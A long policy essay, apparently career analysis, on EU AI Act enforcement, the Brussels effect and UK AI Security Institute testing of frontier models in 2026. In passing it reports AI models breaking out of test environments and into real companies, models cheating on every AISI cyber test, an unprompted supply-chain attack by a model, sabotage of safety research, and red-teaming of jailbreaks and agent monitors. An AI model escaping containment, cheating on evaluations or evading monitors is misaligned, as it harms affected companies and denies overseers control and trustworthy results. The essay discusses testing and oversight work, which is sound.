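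The office does get help from its new Lead Scientific Adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), and from the Scientific Panel, which includes several well-known specialists in testing frontier models. But most of the panel's members have other jobs, and none of them can run a case.

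A staff shortage gives each person more influence in some ways. If the 36 people divided their time equally among the four systemic risks the Commission named, each risk would get the equivalent of nine people, including managers and administrators. According to Agence Europe, the technical staff come particularly from cybersecurity, so a biologist who can judge whether a model would help someone make a dangerous virus might have very few colleagues with the same skill. If nobody in the office could judge this without the biologist, q is close to zero.

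But the biologist also needs lawyers to build a case and managers with time to defend it. If the office can handle only two big investigations a year, a third finding will have to wait, however strong it is. The first few specialists in a neglected subject can have unusual influence, but only if the office also hires enough people to act on what they find. An applicant should ask which subjects have no specialist and how many cases the lawyers can handle.

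Better access should make the existing staff more useful. Before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. They can now demand access, although they had not publicly done so by early December.

### Incidents, testing and military AI

The office depends on companies to report incidents to it. On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Benifei's complaint that Brussels learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a corporate blog may therefore be true only of the Parliament.

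Even so, the Commission knew because the companies chose to tell it, at a time that suited them. The Act requires them to report serious incidents without undue delay, but Regnier wouldn't say when OpenAI's report about the Graz wiki had arrived. According to one press account, OpenAI's leadership had known about that episode for weeks before confirming it. The AI Office now has a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, which could help if people trust it.

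A bigger problem is that the Act exempts research, testing and development, and both summer incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly doesn't apply at this stage. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises both positions.

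This dispute matters to anyone who wants to work on loss of control. OpenAI had not yet released one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face. If Scannell is right, the office has little authority over such a model until its developer puts it on the market, and even under the Commission's reading, officials can act only after an escape. These first cases will set a precedent, so the legal officers who work on them may have more influence than most of the engineers.

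The office has almost no authority over military AI. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and national security remains the responsibility of each member state. A job in Brussels is therefore largely irrelevant to autonomous weapons, and someone whose main concern is an arms race would do better in a defence or foreign ministry.

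The objection is weaker for the risks the AI Office was set up to handle. A company that sells a model to the public has to follow the rules for that model, even if an army also buys it, and the summer's incidents came from commercial developers. The exemption would matter much more if governments began building their own frontier models, or if companies kept their strongest models for military customers, because the AI Office would then supervise only the second-best models.

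### Political control

Most of the supervised companies are American, and the Trump administration has attacked the EU's digital rules when they affect American firms. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on US commercial interests, as it did when the Commission tried to fine Google under another law. A commissioner could therefore drop a well-founded case for political reasons. The specialist who built the case couldn't appeal the decision and probably couldn't discuss it in public.

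Politics also affects which risks get attention. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, has asked the AI Office not to waste its limited capacity on "niche concerns" and to follow the priorities of the officials who regulate online platforms. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, has warned against focusing entirely on cyberattacks and loss of control while neglecting fundamental rights. In November the Advisory Forum, which represents business and civil society under the Act, elected her one of its two chairs. Whatever the outcome of this debate, staff in the safety unit will spend most of their time on catastrophic risks, but they will compete for lawyers and the commissioner's attention with colleagues who have to read more than 30 companies' answers about copyright.

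## Do EU rules change AI companies' conduct outside Europe?

The AI Office can order a model off the European market, but that would do little to protect even Europeans from the worst risks. Someone on another continent could still use the model to design a virus that would spread to Europe. So the office is useful against catastrophic risks mainly if companies change what they do everywhere. So far, EU rules have clearly changed what leading American companies write in their safety policies, which apply worldwide, but it is much harder to show that the rules have changed how anyone trains or tests a model.

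### The Brussels effect

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named the effect, argued that the EU can set standards for much of the world without treaties or other countries' help. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run two versions of its business. This is the de facto effect. The de jure effect happens when other governments adopt similar laws, sometimes because companies that already comply lobby for them.

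In *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) names five conditions that must all hold for EU rules to change companies' conduct outside Europe: a large market, regulators with the capacity to act, the political will to make strict rules, customers who can't move elsewhere, and products that are costly to split by region.

Frontier AI meets the first condition fairly well, since the EU has about 450 million people, many of them rich enough to pay for AI. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adds that companies stay in Europe or leave depending on the absolute size of the market, but whether the European version is worth selling elsewhere depends on the market's size relative to their other markets. Siegmann and Anderljung also expect a stronger effect where a few multinational companies dominate, as in frontier AI.

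The EU's rules are also strict enough, at least compared with American federal law. Regulatory capacity is the weakest of the five conditions because the AI Office is short of staff.

Bradford contrasts investors, who can move their money to another country, with consumers, who mostly stay where they are. An AI company can train its models in Texas or Abu Dhabi, but the AI Act applies because the company sells them in Europe, so moving its laboratory wouldn't exempt it. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that customers outside Europe matter too. If EU rules made a model noticeably worse, Americans might switch to a rival, which would give the company a reason to keep a separate version for them. Users would notice if a model refused more of their requests, but they hardly notice testing for dangerous abilities, even though it costs the company money.

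### Which duties reach the rest of the world

Bradford thinks the last condition, the cost of splitting a product, best explains when the effect occurs. Sometimes the obstacle is legal, since two global companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes it is technical, as when a company builds its software around the strictest privacy law. Often one version is just cheaper. Gmeiner (2026), in *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, stresses that an AI company could build separate models for Europe and America, but would pay a lot more to do so.

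How much EU rules change a company's conduct outside Europe depends on what they require. A frontier model is so expensive to train that a company is unlikely to train a second one for Europe, so a copyright policy that keeps certain books out of the training data will probably affect the model everyone gets. A test for dangerous abilities provides information that is relevant wherever people use the model. Security requirements also matter outside Europe, because a thief who steals the weights from a data centre in Virginia has stolen the same model that Europeans use.

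Other duties concern the product, and a company can show a notice, apply a filter or hold back a feature only for users in the EU. It can also easily limit a recall to the EU market. Reports to the AI Office affect people outside the EU only if the people writing them discover a problem.

A company has to finish its risk assessment before it sells a model in Europe, but it could release the model in the United States before the assessment is done. Companies have staggered releases before. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which was the best model in the world for part of that time. The Act's duties did not yet apply, so this example shows only that a company can delay a European release.

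### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote their forecast for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, when the AI Act was still a draft. They tentatively expected parts of the law to have both kinds of Brussels effect. They were most confident about AI systems the Act calls "high-risk", such as those in medical devices or software that manages workers. Nobody can check that part of the forecast yet, because the Digital Omnibus has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later.

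The draft Act had no special rules for general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models. Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw that lawmakers might add some, as they later did. They thought such rules could affect these models worldwide if companies had to change the models fundamentally to comply. It isn't clear that the Act requires such changes, since most of its duties for these models concern testing, security and documentation.

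They thought Congress was unlikely to copy the EU but some states might, most plausibly California. Companies facing state laws might then lobby for a federal one. This forecast has been broadly right so far. California has a law on frontier AI, and federal politicians are still debating one. In December 2025, when Anthropic announced its plan for complying with California's law, it also said a federal standard should include light, flexible transparency rules for only the largest developers and a ban on lying about compliance. This proposal is closer to California's law than to the full European system, so it isn't strong evidence of European influence.

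### What companies have changed

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework covers every model OpenAI has released that is capable enough to fall under these rules, with no separate edition for Europe. Anthropic had published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* five months earlier, which it describes as its way of complying with the Californian law "and other regulatory requirements".

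Both compliance documents cover the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. The Code of Practice lists this risk, but California's law doesn't. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for it, and OpenAI dropped it from its voluntary framework in April 2025, according to Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*. The EU is almost certainly the reason both documents cover it. This is the clearest public evidence of a de facto Brussels effect on frontier AI.

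OpenAI's approach to manipulation may have little effect in practice. OpenAI describes three levels of capability, with examples of each, for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. That could be right, but a company that wanted to do as little as possible would write much the same thing.

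Companies had to change less to follow the rest of the Code's safety chapter. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the Code with documents that AI companies had already published. It found matching passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. So the EU doesn't deserve all the credit when a company that signed the Code tests its models for dangerous abilities.

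The Code can still make these practices harder to abandon. OpenAI could stop covering manipulation in its voluntary framework at any time, but a company that drops a measure in the Code has to explain to the AI Office how else it will comply with the law.

The Code is also spreading as a template. Uuk told Transformer in 2025 that frontier developers had expressed interest in using it as a baseline worldwide. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample safety policy for an imaginary frontier developer by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on what companies' existing policies have in common.

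None of this shows that an EU rule led a company to run a test it would otherwise have skipped, or to delay a model worldwide. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both covered loss of control, but the summer's incidents still happened. Frameworks can't prevent every accident, but these did not ensure that the companies could contain their models.

### Products withheld from Europe

Companies can also respond to strict rules by keeping a product out of Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Regulation seemed to be the main cause of 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets.

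The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. It found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in Europe in the first five months of 2026. This suggests that the Act's duties hadn't made companies give up European customers, although the data end before the AI Office could enforce those duties.

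Companies do treat Europe differently when a rule affects a particular feature. The GovAI study found that image, audio and video features faced greater barriers than text. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a Llama model for images and sound in the EU, blaming the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation, as TechInformed reported. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple is holding back its new Siri from iPhones and iPads in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology companies. Apple says that regulators rejected every proposal it made, and it has given no launch date.

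Apple can do this because it can switch Siri off for Europeans without rebuilding the iPhone, but an AI company can't undo a model's training for European users alone.

### Did California and New York copy the EU?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage the risk of disaster, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require something similar of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws closely resemble the EU's rules for the most capable models.

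| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full version to the AI Office, summary to the public | Published | Published |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |
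| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Despite the resemblance, the details suggest that California mostly wrote its law independently of the Code. The law leaves out manipulation, which its drafters would probably have included if they had worked from the Code. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The legislature had also passed a tougher bill in August 2024, almost a year before the Code was finished, though the governor vetoed it.

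A likelier explanation is that EU and California lawmakers borrowed from the same companies' policies. Anthropic published its first policy for managing catastrophic risks in September 2023, and OpenAI says its framework draws on a proposal by METR for such policies. Lawmakers in both places could have turned these promises into law without looking at each other's work.

California law also has some influence on AI companies' conduct elsewhere. OpenAI's framework classifies a risk as systemic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a threshold taken from California's SB 53. The framework also covers the risk that some models OpenAI uses only internally could get around human oversight. SB 53 explicitly requires this, while lawyers and the Commission disagree about how far the AI Act applies before a model is released. California may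 have done more than the EU about internal use, which matters a great deal after the summer's incidents.

American politicians and companies also have little reason to credit the EU. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators and for permission to coordinate with competitors on safety, but did not mention that Europe had already put much of this into law. Amodei may have taken these ideas from the EU or reached them independently.

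Congress would also find parts of the AI Act hard to copy. Gmeiner argues that several of its main duties would conflict with the First Amendment, which strictly limits government interference with speech. American courts can't object when a company chooses to apply the same duties worldwide, because no American authority is forcing it to. If Gmeiner is right, some European rules can reach Americans only through the de facto effect.

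The EU is also trying diplomacy. It renewed its push for a global AI pact after the American midterm elections, hoping that a weakened Donald Trump would make agreement more likely, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said this would take time.

### Can the EU regulate an industry it mostly lacks?

Sceptics say that the EU is not an AI superpower. Apart from Mistral, it has few well-known developers of large models, so most of the important decisions are made elsewhere. The usual reply is that the AI Act applies to companies that sell their models in the EU, wherever they are based, so the EU doesn't need an AI industry of its own to influence them. This reply holds as long as companies sell their best models in Europe.

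EU rules may not always change AI companies' conduct outside Europe. Companies have started to release some of their most dangerous models only to selected organisations. The GovAI study reports that US export controls made Anthropic withdraw both the widely available Fable and the restricted Mythos, and suggests that US national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Even EU authorities waited three months for Anthropic's strongest model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). If the US government can decide which models Europeans get, the AI Office's influence depends partly on American goodwill.

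Others worry that EU rules will slow American companies more than Chinese ones. American developers earn more in Europe, so they have more to lose by ignoring its rules, while Chinese developers can rely on their home market. If the rules slow technical progress, they could help China catch up. People who make this argument usually add that a Chinese company would use very advanced AI in worse ways than an American one.

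AI companies do differ in their conduct. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code with companies' own safety frameworks. It lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. European rules may therefore put the most pressure on companies that already do more on safety.

But the argument depends on the rules significantly delaying American companies, and there is little sign of that. The Code mostly covers things they were already doing, and the GovAI study could not confidently attribute any delay to the AI Act. The argument is also strongest if advanced AI turns out to be easy to control, so that the main question is who gets it first. If control is hard, extra testing by the leading companies is worth some delay. Siegmann and Anderljung add that China has often borrowed from EU law, including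 on data protection and chemicals, so it might adopt parts of the European approach, but they doubt it would accept limits on the state's own use of AI.

The argument would be stronger if the AI Office forced an American company to suspend its best model for months while a Chinese rival kept improving. An official proposing such a suspension should take seriously the risk that the rival would gain ground.

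### Pressure from Washington

In November 2025 US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said any cut in the 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium would depend on the EU weakening its digital laws. Commission vice-president Teresa Ribera called this "blackmail", according to ECFR's *Thrown under the omnibus*. The threat concerned the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, but Washington could easily make the same threat over AI.

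The Commission has resisted some of the pressure. According to CEPA, a think tank, the Digital Omnibus package left both of those laws unchanged, and the day before publishing it the Commission opened three investigations into cloud services under the Digital Markets Act. But opening an investigation commits the Commission to little, and imposing a penalty that Washington dislikes would be stronger evidence of resistance.

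Threats can weaken the Brussels effect even if they never change a decision. Rebuilding a test environment is expensive, so a company that expects the Commission to back down may produce a document instead. Christoph warns that enforcement could end in paperwork that satisfies the law but reveals little about safety. Officials can probably best prevent this by testing some of the companies' claims themselves.

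### One official's reach

Suppose the specialist in the AI Office notices that a company checked its test environment with too weak a model. If the company rebuilds the environment, people everywhere are safer. If the specialist instead persuades the company to show European users a warning, only those users benefit. V in the formula is far larger in the first case, though the two jobs might have the same title and salary.

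An official deserves only part of the credit for a rule's effects outside Europe. If the company would have rebuilt the environment anyway, or California would soon have required it to, the EU has only made the change happen sooner. An official in Brussels probably adds most by using powers that the American states lack, especially the power to access a model and check its developer's claims about it. Christoph also describes an international network, including the EU, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea, that is developing shared methods for evaluating models. Other regulators in the network could reuse a good European test.

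The people who revise the Code can also have influence outside Europe, since what they write may end up in a company's worldwide policy, as the passage on manipulation did. They need colleagues who will check whether the company follows that policy. Applicants therefore have reason to ask whether a job deals with how companies build, test and secure their models, or mainly with what European customers see.

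## What does UK government testing of AI models change?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has none of the AI Office's legal powers. But *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, at a time when the AI Office could not yet insist on testing any. Companies have fixed some of the flaws AISI found, and governments pay attention to its results. However, other testers might have found many of the same flaws, and in autumn 2026 the White House showed how easily others can cut off AISI's access.

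### What happens in a test

Companies give the AI Security Institute (AISI) access under memoranda of understanding with the British government, and courts generally can't enforce these memoranda. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere had made such agreements by the end of 2025, according to Beaumont, then AISI's director. AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026.

This access can go much deeper than a customer's. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mentions non-public tools and details of safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access at various stages of development. OpenAI also supplied versions of its models with some guardrails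 removed, according to *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI partnership strengthens AI security through joint red teaming*. When a chatbot doesn't explain how to grow a virus, it may be unable to, or its guardrails may be blocking the answer. Without the guardrails, testers can tell which, and can estimate what a criminal would gain by getting past them.

The testers mostly want to know how much harm a model could do and how hard it is to make it do so. They measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system, and with longer simulations, in which it has to carry out a whole attack. They test safeguards by trying to get past them, as the red team did with its anthrax prompts. AISI also looks for misbehaviour that no user asked for. In 2025 it ran such tests on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus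 4.5, and in 2026 it examined whether models would sabotage safety research.

The quality of a test depends a lot on details that only the people running it are likely to notice, so even a fairly junior researcher can make it much better or worse. An AI agent can do more if it has longer to work, so a tester who sets a small computing budget will get a low score and may wrongly conclude that the model is safe. AISI warned that low-budget tests could distort decisions about whether to release a model, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Somebody also has to read what the model did as well as its score, because models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability.

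AISI shares its findings with the developer, Britain's national security bodies and foreign governments, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It makes much less public, and had published only two detailed evaluations when Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* appeared. In 2026 it also published results for models including Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

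The developer then decides what to do. It can fix the flaw, delay the model or release it unchanged, and AISI can't stop it.

Companies have, though, let AISI test models that the AI Act may not yet cover, and the AI Office can't be sure of the same access. Someone who worries mainly about what happens inside an AI lab before release may therefore learn more in London, as long as companies keep agreeing to the tests.

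### Flaws that developers fix

The best evidence of fixes comes from tests of safeguards against biological misuse. Beaumont reports that this work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes or better filters, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own account on brainai-pro.pages.dev. AISI doesn't seem to have published a count of the flaws that companies fixed.

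Beaumont also mentions 62,000 vulnerabilities from an exercise with the security company Gray Swan. According to Raconteur, these came from 1.8 million attempts to make 22 anonymised models misbehave, or about one success in every 29 attempts. Many of the successes presumably exploited the same few weaknesses, so companies probably have fewer than 62,000 separate flaws to fix.

Safeguards on AI models have improved while the AI Security Institute (AISI) has been testing them. In April 2024, AISI found that even basic jailbreaks worked on the public models it tried. By late 2025, some models could be broken only with long, sophisticated attacks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other for certain kinds of request. It also reports vulnerabilities in every system AISI had tested.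 AISI can't take credit for all of the improvement, because companies have their own security staff and reasons to avoid a scandal.

The companies have other outside testers too. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names CAISI and the nonprofit METR alongside AISI. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says CAISI's research in partnership with AISI led to concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, but an outsider can't tell which government's staff found what.

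For an ordinary jailbreak, q is probably high. If AISI had missed it, somebody else would often have found it within months, so AISI's contribution is to protect people in the meantime. AISI probably adds more where testers need secret or specialised knowledge. Anthropic values governments for their expertise in national security, and a private firm can't easily ask an intelligence agency what terrorists are trying to build.

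AISI has also worked on defences against models that work against their own makers. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that no developer had any such protection when AISI started, so its researchers invented defences in simulations and then attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun using monitors that check what AI agents have done, and an AISI team now tries to get past frontier companies' monitors. Irving doesn't claim that AISI persuaded the companies to adopt monitors. But few outsiders can test a company's internal monitors, and the summer's incidents suggest that getting them right is very valuable.

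### Advice to ministers and allied governments

AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, based on two years of tests. The government promised to use it to inform policy decisions but didn't name any. AISI found that the length of some cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months, Digit reported. By the following spring, AISI was describing a faster pace, with recent models above its earlier trends. A minister relying only on the December report would therefore have had badly outdated information by the summer.

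Without the report, ministers could still have read similar measurements from METR and other nonprofits. But they would not have had government technical staff to explain the numbers in private and answer follow-up questions. Such advice is useful but leaves little public evidence.

AISI's 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview is a more visible case. It found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Irving writes that the British government, other governments and outside experts widely picked up the results. Mythos also led to crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, but there is no evidence that AISI's results prompted them. Anthropic would have publicised its model anyway. AISI contributed an independent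 check, which a finance minister would reasonably want because a company that calls its own product dangerously powerful is also advertising it.

The best example of a single person's influence is smaller. Within days of arriving in 2024, Irving helped make sure the wording of the Seoul Commitments was technically correct. These were safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in South Korea that May. The summit would have gone ahead without Irving, and the companies would have signed something. But a loose definition can let a company claim to have kept a promise while doing very little, and a generalist official might not spot the problem.

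Irving doesn't identify any specific changes to the wording, so nobody can say how much difference this made. The example does show how q has changed. In spring 2024, very few people in any government had Irving's experience, and the next-best person to check the text might have been much worse. AISI has since hired enough specialists that a newcomer doing the same check would be easier to replace.

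Irving also writes that technical work has often informed important policy choices behind the scenes, adding "I assure you it is happening". This is probably true, but a reader who wants to estimate p has only Irving's assurance as evidence.

### Shared software and institutes abroad

AISI's most widely used product may be Inspect, software it made freely available in 2024. Testers use it to set a model tasks, give it tools and score the results. Beaumont says governments, companies and academics use Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that its users include several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American. AISI has added dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for confining AI agents to a safe environment and, in June 2026, parts of the research software behind its own evaluations.

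Without Inspect, evaluators would still have tested language models, as they did before it existed, but they would have spent more time building tools and found it harder to repeat one another's tests. The benefit to each user may be modest, but Inspect has many users, and no company can take that benefit away by refusing access. An engineer who would never publish a paper on AI risk could do a great deal of good by making Inspect more reliable.

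According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries, including France and Japan, have followed Britain's example and set up bodies similar to AISI, often with British help. AISI helped launch a network of these bodies, which ran a joint exercise in 2025 on how AI agents leak sensitive information, commit fraud and attack computers. AISI made an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June.

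Some of these bodies would exist without AISI. The United States had an institute within months of Britain's, and the two countries signed a partnership in April 2024. AISI probably made more difference in smaller countries, because they could borrow its methods instead of inventing their own. If they become good at testing, AISI's tests will add less, which would be good for the world but would lower the counterfactual impact of a job at AISI.

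AISI also funds research elsewhere. Its Alignment Project, which has £27 million from AISI and its partners, chose 60 projects in February 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should avoid becoming a research funder and concentrate on what only it can do, such as developing Inspect into an industry standard.

### The White House request

In autumn 2026 AISI temporarily lost some of the access that its best-known work depends on. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and made it available only to American organisations. Jones reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before a release, but OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra at around the same time. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, describes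 British fears that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

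The American worry had some basis, because a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software endangers anyone who hasn't yet patched them, and it is safer for fewer people to have the model until they do. But Britain also has hospitals and banks to protect, and a rule that Americans always get access first means British officials learn about a dangerous model later than they need to.

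The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. According to the newspaper, AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister (cited in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). President Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*).

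Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, since 40 days passed between the launch and the Telegraph's story.

American testing could continue throughout. CAISI has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The world therefore lost a second opinion on the newest models, and Britain and its allies lost direct knowledge of them. There is no public sign that anyone missed a dangerous flaw as a result.

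On 28 September, AISI also reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) without being asked to, and did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. AISI can test any model whose weights are public, and in July it assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. By AISI's measurements, recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Without special access, AISI could therefore still study dangerous abilities about half a year after they first appeared, but it couldn't warn anyone before a release.

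A long interruption would therefore remove most of the value of a post testing unreleased models, but would barely affect an engineer working on Inspect. If the Telegraph is right that a minister's lobbying restored the access, the policy officials who briefed Narayan may have mattered more to AISI's testing during those weeks than any of its testers.

Seventeen days is not long, but the White House needed only a request to interrupt the testing, and it could make another.

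### Does testing without legal powers help the companies most?

A more basic objection to AISI's work is that testing could give companies credibility they haven't earned. A company that has let AISI test a model can tell customers and politicians that a government body examined it, even though AISI could not have blocked the release and the company may have ignored some of what AISI found. Testing could also weaken the case for regulation, because ministers can point to the tests when someone asks what they are doing about AI.

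Anthropic lists AISI's tests among its voluntary safety commitments, and the government's factsheet describes AISI's work as "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development". AISI also depends on companies letting it test their models, which gives it a reason not to embarrass them. Nobody has shown that AISI softened a finding for this reason, but much of its work is private, so outsiders would struggle to find out. By October, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

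AISI's reply has to be pieced together from its leaders' writing. Beaumont argues that developers keep coming back because the tests are rigorous and concern real risks, and that the work leads to fixes. Irving argued in 2024 that bringing risks into the open lets governments and the public make informed decisions. AISI has also published results that are unflattering to developers, including those on Astra and on cheating. The tests don't seem to have made ministers complacent either. The day after the Telegraph reported that access was back, Narayan was due to give a speech warning that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

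This reply is good when the company can fix the flaw. The company gets a safer product, AISI gets to see the model, and a legal power might add little. The reply is much weaker when the model is too dangerous to release at all. The company then has to give up revenue, perhaps while a rival goes ahead, and AISI can only advise against release. There seems to be no public case of a company cancelling or delaying a model because of an AISI result.

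Testing can do harm besides giving false reassurance. The AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that in July 2026 one of its own tests affected a real software project.

AISI could answer much of the objection by being more open about its tests, without any new law. If it routinely published how long it had with each model, what access it got and how many serious flaws remained on the day of release, a company could no longer use the mere fact of a test as an endorsement. Companies might respond by offering less access. A researcher at AISI who found a way to publish more without losing that access would be doing something few people elsewhere could do.

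## How did British and EU priorities after 2024 change the case?

From 2024 to early 2026, leaders in London and Brussels talked more about the economic benefits of AI than about its dangers. Technical jobs did surprisingly well, keeping most of their budgets and tasks. Officials who hoped to write new laws did much worse, at least in Britain, which still has no law on frontier AI.

### The British bill that never came

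Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. Such a law would have removed AISI's main weakness.

The government then turned towards growth. In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, launched a plan to spread AI through the economy, and a month later Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Ministers kept putting the bill off. When asked in parliament in April 2026 about compulsory safety assessments for dangerous AI systems, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, still replied that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI at the point of use, while AISI built up evidence about the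 risks (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). This approach suits a diagnostic tool, which a health regulator can check in the hospital that uses it, but it doesn't help with a model that breaks out of its developer's test environment before it has any users.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a joint committee of the UK Parliament reasonably concluded that in these years the government had concentrated on AI's benefits for economic growth, but had also taken important steps to reduce some risks, especially to national security.

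For an official working on the bill, V in the formula stayed the same, because a good law on frontier AI would still have been valuable. But p fell almost to zero once ministers stopped wanting one. A finished draft can become useful again if ministers change their minds, but until then the official can't publish it or take it to another employer.

### What AISI's new name changed

The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, while its priorities were shifting. The institute's original scope covered both safety and security, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. "Safety" is the broader word, since "security" suggests an attacker. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that the government had taken safety to mean preventing harm from AI, "whether accidental or deliberate".

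Kyle said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. SC UK's *More Than a Name* lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. The remit no longer includes bias or freedom of speech.

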